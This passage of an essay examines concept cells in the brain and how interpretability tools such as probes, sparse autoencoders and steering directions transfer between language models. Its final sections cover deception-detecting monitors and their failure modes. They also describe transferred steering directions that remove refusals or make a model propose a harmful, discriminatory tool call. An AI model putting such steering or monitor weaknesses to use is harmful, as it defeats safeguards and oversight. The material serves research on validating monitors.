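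The result depends on how much information each memory contains. If each took only 100 bits, the synapses of 50 neurons could store all 5,000 memories, and using one neuron per memory would require 100 times as many neurons as necessary.

Collins and Jin also compare two published computer models. In one, by John Hopfield, 1,000 neurons store memories in slightly under a million shared synapses. Each memory contains 216 bits, so the synapses could in theory hold about 4,500 memories, but performance deteriorates at around 250 because the memories interfere with one another. The other model gives every memory its own cell. With 500 extra cells, it would use about as many synapses as Hopfield's and hold twice as many memories.

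A system like this needs two populations of cells, one that represents the input with a distributed code and another whose cells respond to specific memories. This fits what Magyar and Collins later found in the hippocampus, where a minority of cells were highly active and most were nearly silent. But as we saw, a continuous range of sparsities would produce similar data.

The storage argument removes an objection to very selective cells, but it doesn't show that the brain has them. It could also apply to artificial networks, since they store knowledge in their weights and each unit in a large language model has thousands of weights. A unit for Barack Obama would then be efficient because the model stores so many facts about him, while a unit for an obscure village would be wasteful. But Collins and Jin assume that the system assigns an unused cell to each new memory, and ordinary training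 has no such step.

### Fast learning without interference

The hippocampus may use sparse codes for a reason that doesn't apply to most artificial networks. In 1971 David Marr proposed that they allow it to store a new memory quickly without damaging old ones. If each memory activates a random half of the neurons, changing the connections of the active neurons to store one memory disturbs half of the neurons that any other memory uses. If the active fraction is instead 0.54%, as Waydo and colleagues estimated for the MTL, storing a memory disturbs about one in 185.

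In 1995, McClelland and colleagues developed this into a theory of two learning systems. The hippocampus learns single events quickly, using sparse, separate codes, while the cortex learns slowly, using overlapping codes that help it generalize. Bowers and colleagues accept the theory's explanation of the hippocampus but dispute its explanation of the cortex.

A person may meet someone once and need to remember the meeting. Ordinary training changes a network's weights in millions of small steps, with examples of different things mixed together, so a new example rarely overwrites an old one. If concept cells are sparse because the brain needs to store memories quickly, CLIP's units can't have the same cause. Cetin and colleagues had to add a penalty to bring a language model's activity below 1%.

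I think this is the most serious objection to the third premise, because it explains a difference as well as a similarity. The visual cortex has less need to store single events, and its code is less sparse than that of the hippocampus. Patients' cells can also take on a new association after one or two trials. But Marr's proposal accounts for sparsity better than for invariance, because a system that only had to keep memories apart could use different cells for two photographs of Jennifer Aniston.

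### Selective units may be cheap

Selective units may also arise easily in any large system. Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin (2018) argue this in *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional brain* from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, where random vectors are almost perpendicular. A unit whose weights point towards one input therefore responds only weakly to the others, and a simple threshold can remove those weak responses. For 2.7 million random points drawn from a ball in 100 dimensions, the probability is over 99% that every point could have a unit that responds to it and to none of the others.

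That shows only that such units can exist. Calvo Tapia, Tyukin and Makarov (2019), in *Universal principles justify the existence of concept cells*, simulated how they might develop. With random weights, at most 37% of their units responded to exactly one stimulus, whatever the number of inputs per unit. This is because a unit's chance of responding to exactly one of *L* stimuli is highest when its threshold gives it a 1/*L* chance of responding to each, and that highest chance is about 1/*e*, or 37%.

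The simulated units then learned by a version of Hebb's rule, which strengthens inputs that are active when the unit responds. With only a few inputs per unit, learning didn't help. Somewhere between 10 and 20 inputs, the share of selective units rose steeply and soon approached 100%.

Separating one point from all others is nearly the opposite of invariance, because a second photograph of Aniston is a different point. Calvo Tapia and colleagues therefore added a second layer that receives several stimuli in close succession and learns to respond to all of them. In a demonstration with sound waves, first-layer units learned to respond to individual waves, and second-layer units learned to respond to a musical note regardless of the wave's phase. The second layer grouped the stimuli because the experimenters presented them together. With the other settings fixed, doubling the number of stimuli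 to be grouped requires about eight times as many inputs.

Real images and words are far from random points. In *Symphony of high-dimensional brain* (2019), Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin report that Geoffrey Hinton raised this objection. They reply that their results don't require independent or evenly spread data, as long as the data don't crowd into tiny regions of the space. This condition can be hard to check. Data with thousands of coordinates can still lie close to a surface with few dimensions, and then the guarantee fails.

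Gorban and colleagues see the geometry as a reason to expect natural and artificial intelligence to converge. If they are right, the geometry would be a common cause of the kind the third premise requires, but a weak one. It would lead us to expect selective units in almost any large system that learns by a suitable rule, whatever the units respond to. We therefore could not tell from finding such units in both a brain and a network whether the two share features.

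### Shared world or copied concepts

The usual explanation for shared features is that brains and networks learn about the same world. Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, give a version based on compression. A learner with limited resources can save effort with a shortcut, such as recognizing cows by the grass around them, but each setting in which the shortcut fails adds exceptions to remember. Suppose the shortcut takes 100 bits plus 10 for every new setting, while a description of the cow itself takes 200 bits and works everywhere. The shortcut takes fewer bits until the tenth new setting and more after it. Any learner that meets enough variety should therefore settle on what stays the same across settings.

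Dittrich and Kinne acknowledge that similar images, tasks and architectures could be a simpler explanation for the likeness between brains and networks. To test this, they propose keeping the data and architecture fixed and varying the kinds of change a network is exposed to. If their own account is right, networks exposed to changes like those an animal encounters should resemble its brain more closely, even when they are no more accurate on ordinary images.

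Many networks learn from what people write, which neither account allows for. CLIP learned from image captions, and language models learn from text. People write "Spider-Man" under photographs, drawings and costumes because they already have the concept. A network that learns to predict these captions has to group the same images together. Its unit for Spider-Man may therefore be a copy of a human concept. If so, the unit is not evidence that the network arrived at the concept independently.

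The contrast between CLIP and InceptionV1 fits this explanation. InceptionV1 learned from category labels, and its face unit responded to photographs but not noticeably to drawings or text. But the two networks also differ in architecture and in the amount and variety of their training data, so the captions CLIP learned from may not be the reason for the contrast.

Other results suggest that networks don't need captions to develop some of the structure they share with people. Schwettmann and colleagues used a single linear layer to connect GPT-J to an image network trained without any text, and the language model could use the image network's output. Robinson and Bonner found that vision transformers trained with captions and those trained on images alone both had more specialized brain-predicting units than transformers trained on category labels. But even a network trained on images alone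 depends on what people chose to photograph. Both studies also concern broad visual structure, and neither looked for units that respond to an individual across photographs, drawings and names.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Several of these explanations may be partly true. They predict different results when researchers change one condition and keep the rest of the network and its data the same:

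| Explanation | What brains and networks would share | What to change | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks have few solutions | Axes and features, if the task is the same | Make the task harder at a fixed width | More units match between training runs, whether or not they are selective |
| Energy costs and non-negative activity | Format, and features if the latent variables are the same | Penalize activity and forbid negative values | Units respond to fewer variables each |
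| Holding several things at once | Format | Increase the number of items to hold | More selective units |
| Fast storage of single events | Nothing, unless the network also has to do it | Require the network to remember events it meets once | Sparser activity with less overlap |
| High-dimensional geometry | Format | Replace meaningful inputs with random patterns | Selective units still appear |
| Concepts copied from people | Features named in the text | Remove all captions and text | Units for individuals lose their invariance or disappear |

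Researchers have already run small versions of some of these experiments, though none used a large model. Bowers and colleagues varied whether a network had to hold several items. Zhou and Klindt tested part of the second row by training networks that differed only in whether their activity could be negative. In simulations by Calvo Tapia and colleagues, units became selective even for random patterns.

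The last row matters most for the claim that different learners discover the same features. Marmosets have hippocampal neurons that respond to both the face and the voice of a particular family member, and they can't have learned this from captions. Researchers could train a network on video and sound from a marmoset colony, without names or labels, and test whether any of its units respond to both the face and the voice of one animal. If they do, the network will have learned a feature for an individual without copying it from people.

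An easier test could use existing models. Some things appear often in CLIP's training images but rarely in the captions, such as a particular sofa in a furniture seller's photographs. If CLIP learns only what people name, it should have no unit or SAE feature that responds to that sofa across different views. Patients do have cells that respond to people and things that matter only to them.

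## How far interpretations carry over between architectures

The last step of the argument from concept cells is that an interpretation made in one network should hold in another. Whether it does depends on what researchers try to reuse:

| What researchers reuse | Example | What the second network needs |
|---|---|---|
| A unit's label | "This unit responds to bridges" | Shared axes, so that it has a matching unit |
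| A probe, a small classifier that detects one property from activations | A lie detector | Enough shared geometry for a linear map to carry the probe over |
| A steering direction, which researchers add to activations to change behaviour | A direction that makes a model refuse requests | The same, and the direction must also affect the output in the same way |
| A sparse autoencoder (SAE) dictionary | Thousands of features from one layer | Shared geometry across the whole layer |
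| A circuit | How a model continues a repeated phrase | Shared features with similar connections |
| A research method | Training an SAE | At most a shared format |

In the two-unit example, the label "grandmother" for the first unit is false in the rotated network. But researchers can show both networks the same inputs and fit a linear map from the first network's activations to the second's. The map turns the grandmother direction (1, 0) into (0.7, 0.7), which is the grandmother direction in the rotated network. A linear map can also stretch or shrink directions, so distances between activations don't have to match exactly across the two networks.

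### Stitching two models together

The method comes from research on image networks. As *NinaXander* (2026) recounts, Lenc and Vedaldi tested whether two networks had equivalent representations by connecting them through a small trainable layer while keeping the networks' own weights fixed. If the combined network still works, its second half can use what the first half produces.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, did this with a smaller and a larger language model from the same family:

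1. They ran the same text through both models and recorded the residual stream at one layer of each, choosing the layer of the larger model that correlated best with the smaller model's layer.
2. They fitted two linear maps with constant offsets, one from the small model to the large one and one back. Training minimized the squared error of each map and also penalized the pair if one map didn't undo the other.
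3. They ran text through the early layers of one model, applied the map, and continued in the later layers of the other.

They then measured the loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better:

| Models | Small model alone | Large model alone | Small, then large | Large, then small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
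| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

All six combinations predicted text worse than either complete model, though one GPT-2 combination came within 0.01 of the small model. The maps preserve much of the information the second half uses, but not what makes the larger model better.

The same maps can move an entire SAE. Chen and colleagues map the large model's activation vector down, apply the small model's SAE, and map the result back up. Because the maps are linear, they can merge them with the SAE's weights:

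new encoder = (map down) × (old encoder)

new decoder = (old decoder) × (map up)

In the Gemma pair, the transferred SAE left up to 42% of the variance unexplained. One reason is that the small Gemma model has 2,304 dimensions and the large one has 3,584, so the transferred directions can't cover the other 1,280. Transferred SAEs were more useful as a starting point for further training. In the Pythia pair, starting from one reduced the computation by 30% to 50% for an SAE that explains about 90% of the variance.

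Probes transferred better. Averaged over eight classification tasks, a probe trained on the small Pythia model was about as accurate on the large model's mapped activations as one trained on the large model itself. Steering directions that made Gemma answer in another language worked well after transfer for some languages and poorly for others. They tended to work better for more common languages.

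Chen and colleagues also compared two kinds of feature by rewriting sentences so that the structure stayed the same but the meaning changed. Structural features, such as one for the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either well or badly. A feature for Jennifer Aniston would be semantic, so we can't tell from good average results whether it would transfer.

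### Steering a model with another model's direction

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, proposed that a linear map with an offset connects any two models that share training data and a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. They fitted such a map from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B and used it to transfer a steering direction that stops a model from refusing harmful requests. The transferred direction had the same effect as the larger model's own direction, although they averaged over only 15 samples at each steering strength.

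They also report that the SAE dictionaries of the two models are close to linear transformations of each other, but this evidence is doubtful. They matched the 16,384 entries by position, although separately trained SAEs order their entries arbitrarily. The best linear fit left an error of about 114. If each direction has length 1, as is usual, this is about what unrelated dictionaries would give. The whole dictionary would then have a length of √16,384, or 128, and a fit to 3,584 unrelated columns would remove about 22% of the squared length by chance, leaving an error of 128 × √0.78, or about 113. Random matrices gave much larger errors, but this would also happen if their entries were larger.

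Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted their map without running any text through the models. They matched the vectors that each model uses to turn its final activations into token predictions, using 100,000 tokens. Directions for behaviours such as flattery and refusal then carried over from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion. Gemma 2 models of different sizes arrange their tokens much less similarly, but Chen and Bello's teams still transferred directions between two of them, so a similar arrangement of tokens doesn't seem to be necessary for transfer.

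Bello and colleagues note that Oozeer and colleagues, in a concurrent study, reported mixed or negative results with linear maps and mainly used a nonlinear map instead.

In *VERS* (2026), a direction from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters shortened the reasoning of larger Qwen3 models, up to one with 235 billion. But a tool that depends on many directions, which describes activations in words and rebuilds them from the description, transferred only partly. The rebuilt activations kept 63% of the variance on the small model and 33% to 39% on two larger ones.

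Successful steering doesn't prove that a mapped direction matches the target model's own direction. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) mapped emotion directions between models that process images and text. In four pairings, the mapped text directions steered the target selectively, even though their cosine similarity with the target's own directions was only 0.18 to 0.29. Mapping did not help every pair of models.

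### From a transformer to Mamba

Transformers use attention, which lets each token draw directly on earlier ones. Mamba instead keeps a running summary of the text, called its state, and updates it token by token. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with a Mamba model of similar size trained on the same text with the same tokenizer.

Researchers compared Pythia, a transformer, with Mamba, a state-space model, by training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 24,576 entries on every layer of both models and running 1 million tokens through them. For each Pythia feature, they looked for the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most strongly with it. The average correlation was 0.74. It was 0.76 between Pythia and a copy trained from a different random start, and 0.81 between two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model. Most of the gap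 between 0.74 and 1 therefore comes from the SAEs, and changing the architecture lowers the average by only 0.02 more than changing the random start does. Individual units showed almost no similarity between the two models.

The best matches, with correlations close to 1, were mostly simple features that responded to single tokens, such as punctuation marks, digits or word endings. More complex features mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8, often because the paired features shared a theme but responded most strongly to different examples. As in Lan and colleagues' comparison, the sample is too small to judge rare features. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) uses 10 million tokens instead.

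Wang and colleagues also compared how a transformer and Mamba continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains the token A followed by B, and A appears again, both models tend to predict B. In a transformer, one attention head brings information about A to the position of B, and a second head uses it to find B when A returns. Mamba has no attention heads, so the researchers looked for equivalent parts by replacing activations along particular routes with those from an altered text and checking whether the prediction of B got weaker. They found that a short convolution, which mixes neighbouring tokens, combines A and B at the position after B, and that the model stores the result in its state at layer 17.

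Both models link B to the token before it and retrieve B when that token returns, so the same description of the algorithm applies to both. The description of the parts has to change because Mamba has no attention heads. Wang and colleagues note that they compared the circuits only qualitatively, and that features the SAEs missed may differ more between architectures.

### What happened in 110 pairs of models

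The studies of steering in text-only models described so far mostly stayed within one model family. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) tested every pairing of 11 models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers transferred three kinds of tool between models: a direction that causes refusal, a direction that picks the correct answer to a question, and a probe that tells positive reviews from negative ones. They used labelled examples to build the tools in the source model, but fitted the maps between models on unlabelled text.

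For refusal and correct answers, they measured what share of the effect of the target's own tool the transferred tool achieved:

recovery = (effect of transferred tool − baseline) / (effect of target's own tool − baseline)

If a model refuses none of a set of harmless requests, its own direction raises this to 80% and a transferred direction raises it to 60%, recovery is 75%. Results depended heavily on the text used to fit the map:

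| Text used to fit the map | Recovery, refusal | Recovery, science questions | Recovery, TruthfulQA questions | Accuracy on reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Those plus prompts like the tool's own | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Those plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| School maths problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |

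The targets' own probes classified 89.5% of reviews correctly. Random directions recovered at most 1% of the refusal effect. Family and size made little difference when the map had suitable text. A direction from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters steered one with 70 billion as well as the larger model's own direction did. The tools for TruthfulQA and reviews also transferred well between base models and instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests.

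Armstrong and colleagues attribute the differences to coverage. A map can only learn how two models correspond along directions in which its training examples vary. Suppose a tool's direction has a component of 3 along a direction in which the training text varies and a component of 4 along one in which it doesn't. Its total length is 5, so the map covers 3/5 of it and loses the second component. The ordinary questions included 600 of the same kind as the science test, but no candidate answers, and a tool for picking answers depends on how the model represents candidate answers.

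The 102% for refusal is less impressive than it sounds because, when the fitting text includes harmful and harmless requests, the map learns where the target places both groups, and the direction between them is the refusal direction. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could rebuild this direction in the target from the same prompts. Fitting the map on ordinary questions, which gave 54%, is a harder test of whether the models already correspond. The results for answers and reviews are more useful because the transferred tools worked better than anything the researchers could build from the target's unlabelled activations.

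### Probes and steering directions need different maps

A steering direction is a displacement, so researchers can transfer it from model A to model B with the map from A's activations to B's. A probe is a set of weights for scoring an activation vector. To use A's probe on B, researchers have to map B's vector into A's activation space and score it there.

Suppose B is a copy of A in which the first unit's values are twice as large. A displacement of (1, 1) in A becomes (2, 1) in B. Probe weights of (1, 1) become (0.5, 1), because halving the first value restores the original score.

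In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) transferred probes and steering directions between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using the correct map for each tool. They fitted the maps on neutral text and tested them on truthfulness and sentiment. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. Steering directions kept less of their effect than probes did in 11 of 12 comparisons, though nine of the 12 were inconclusive by criteria fixed in advance. Directions that detect a property may therefore carry over between models better than directions that use it to change behaviour. Finding units in two models that respond to the same person, as a concept cell does, would not show that the units have the same role in both.

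### Texture boundaries in networks and mice

One feature first described in artificial networks has a likely counterpart in an animal's brain, but the feature is far simpler than the concept of a person. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) described in detail the detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse texture that Olah and colleagues had cited as evidence for universality. InceptionV1 has 15 of these units in an early layer. A hummingbird's sharp feathers against a blurred background can activate them. AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet have similar units, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. Where the researchers examined the weights, the units combined earlier signals for fine and coarse patterns in the same way.

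In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) found a similar arrangement in mice, although they weren't looking for it. They showed the animals 5,100 photographs, recorded thousands of neurons in the first visual area of the cortex, and trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's responses. For each neuron, they used the network to generate 20 images that differed as much as possible but were all predicted to excite it strongly. The next day, they showed the mice such images and recorded from the same neurons again.

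Many neurons responded to a region with two parts. They responded best to a fixed pattern in one part, and to a texture in the other, even when the texture shifted. About 77% of the neurons responded best to finer detail in the texture part than in the fixed part. Ding and colleagues suggest that such neurons help detect the edges of objects, and they note a close parallel with units in artificial networks.

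The images generated with a convolutional network also worked on the living neurons, where they evoked 75% of the response to each neuron's best image, compared with a predicted 85%. A model with a different architecture produced similar images too, which also suggests that the images don't suit only convolutional networks. The evidence that the neurons resemble InceptionV1's units is weaker, because it comes from comparing descriptions, not from showing both systems the same images. The units may also have no exact equivalent of the neurons' tolerance for shifts in only one part.

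The case supports the idea that different learners find the same low-level features. Boundaries between fine and coarse texture appear in almost any natural scene, and both a mouse and InceptionV1 can learn them without captions. Learning about an individual such as Jennifer Aniston is different, because the learner has to encounter her in particular, and no visual pattern connects her photograph to her name. Results from language models also suggest caution about extending the case to concepts. Wang and colleagues found the best matches for simple features, and Chen and colleagues found that structural features transferred more consistently than semantic ones.

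### Can a safety monitor move to a new model?

Developers could use probes to watch for deception or other dangerous behaviour inside a model. If a probe that works on one model also works on its successor, they can start monitoring the successor sooner. But if they wrongly assume that it works, they may miss dangerous behaviour.

Armstrong and colleagues are optimistic that researchers can reuse interpretability results with only a few unlabelled prompts. Bello and colleagues likewise hope to use small models as test beds for large ones. *PRISM*, by Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), offers some support for this in a safety setting. It studies models that can call software tools and sometimes make a harmful call even while refusing in words. The researchers took directions linked to harmful calls and transferred them to larger models, with up to 70 billion parameters, using maps fitted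 only on harmless requests. Such transfer can also help attackers. In one example, a model with 14 billion parameters refused to filter out job candidates from poor neighbourhoods, but proposed a tool call to do so when the researchers added a direction from a smaller model in the same family.

Some monitors may work across architectures without a map between the models' internal representations. *The Model's Tell* (2026) describes a method for detecting attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. It uses the probabilities that the model assigns to a fixed piece of text, which any language model can provide. Many of the detectors kept substantial performance on models from other families without retraining.

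One reason for caution is that interpretations can fail even within a single model. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found that deception probes for Llama-3.1-8B can fail on new kinds of deception, apparently because they rely on superficial features of their training examples. Even a perfect mapping between two models would carry that flaw from one to the other. In *Rift* (2026), a deception probe transferred across model families, but this result became more fragile when the researchers controlled for text length, so length may explain part of the apparent agreement.

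Interpretations can also fail to carry over between models. Armstrong and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Syed, who mapped a direction for misaligned behaviour across four model families and found that random directions changed behaviour about as much. They attribute an earlier failure of their own maps between reasoning domains to poor coverage. But their coverage score depends only on the tool and the source model's activations, so it can't show whether the target model represents deception differently. Their guarantee applies only if the two models correspond linearly on the relevant data, so a developer would need to check that they do.

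Even a modest loss of accuracy in transfer can matter for a monitor. Suppose a lie detector built for a new model would have an ROC area of 0.95, and one transferred from another model keeps 90% of the margin above chance (0.5), giving 0.905. If the scores for lies and honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, and the threshold flags 1% of honest answers, the share of lies caught falls from 50% to about 32%. Developers can set the threshold using honest answers alone, but they need known lies from the new model to measure the share caught.

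The evidence therefore supports using a transferred probe as a starting point, but not trusting it until it has been validated on the target model. The successful studies relied on such checks. For example, Armstrong and colleagues used labelled tests to measure recovery, excluded target models whose own tools didn't work, and chose the steering strength separately for each target.

### What concept cells add to comparisons between models

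Concept cells add very little evidence about whether an interpretation of one model can be reused in another. Researchers can move a direction from Llama to Gemma and measure its effect, but they have recorded too few neurons from any one patient to fit a comparable map between a hippocampus and a network. The recordings also give no reason to expect labels to carry over, because they show no sign of shared axes between patients. The recovery rates in the 110 pairs of models do not depend on whether the 2005 study found invariant neurons.

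Brains could still provide a more independent comparison. Language models from different companies probably learn from much of the same text, which may partly explain their agreement. Human brains aren't trained on that shared text, but models can copy human concepts from it, so only a comparison with animal brains avoids both problems.

Human recordings also suggest a harder test of transfer. Most of the directions in these studies represent broad properties such as refusal, truth or sentiment. Researchers could instead take a direction for one person from a model that processes images and text, and map it to a model from another family. They could then test whether the mapped direction responds to new photographs of that person and to the written name, but not to the person's colleagues.
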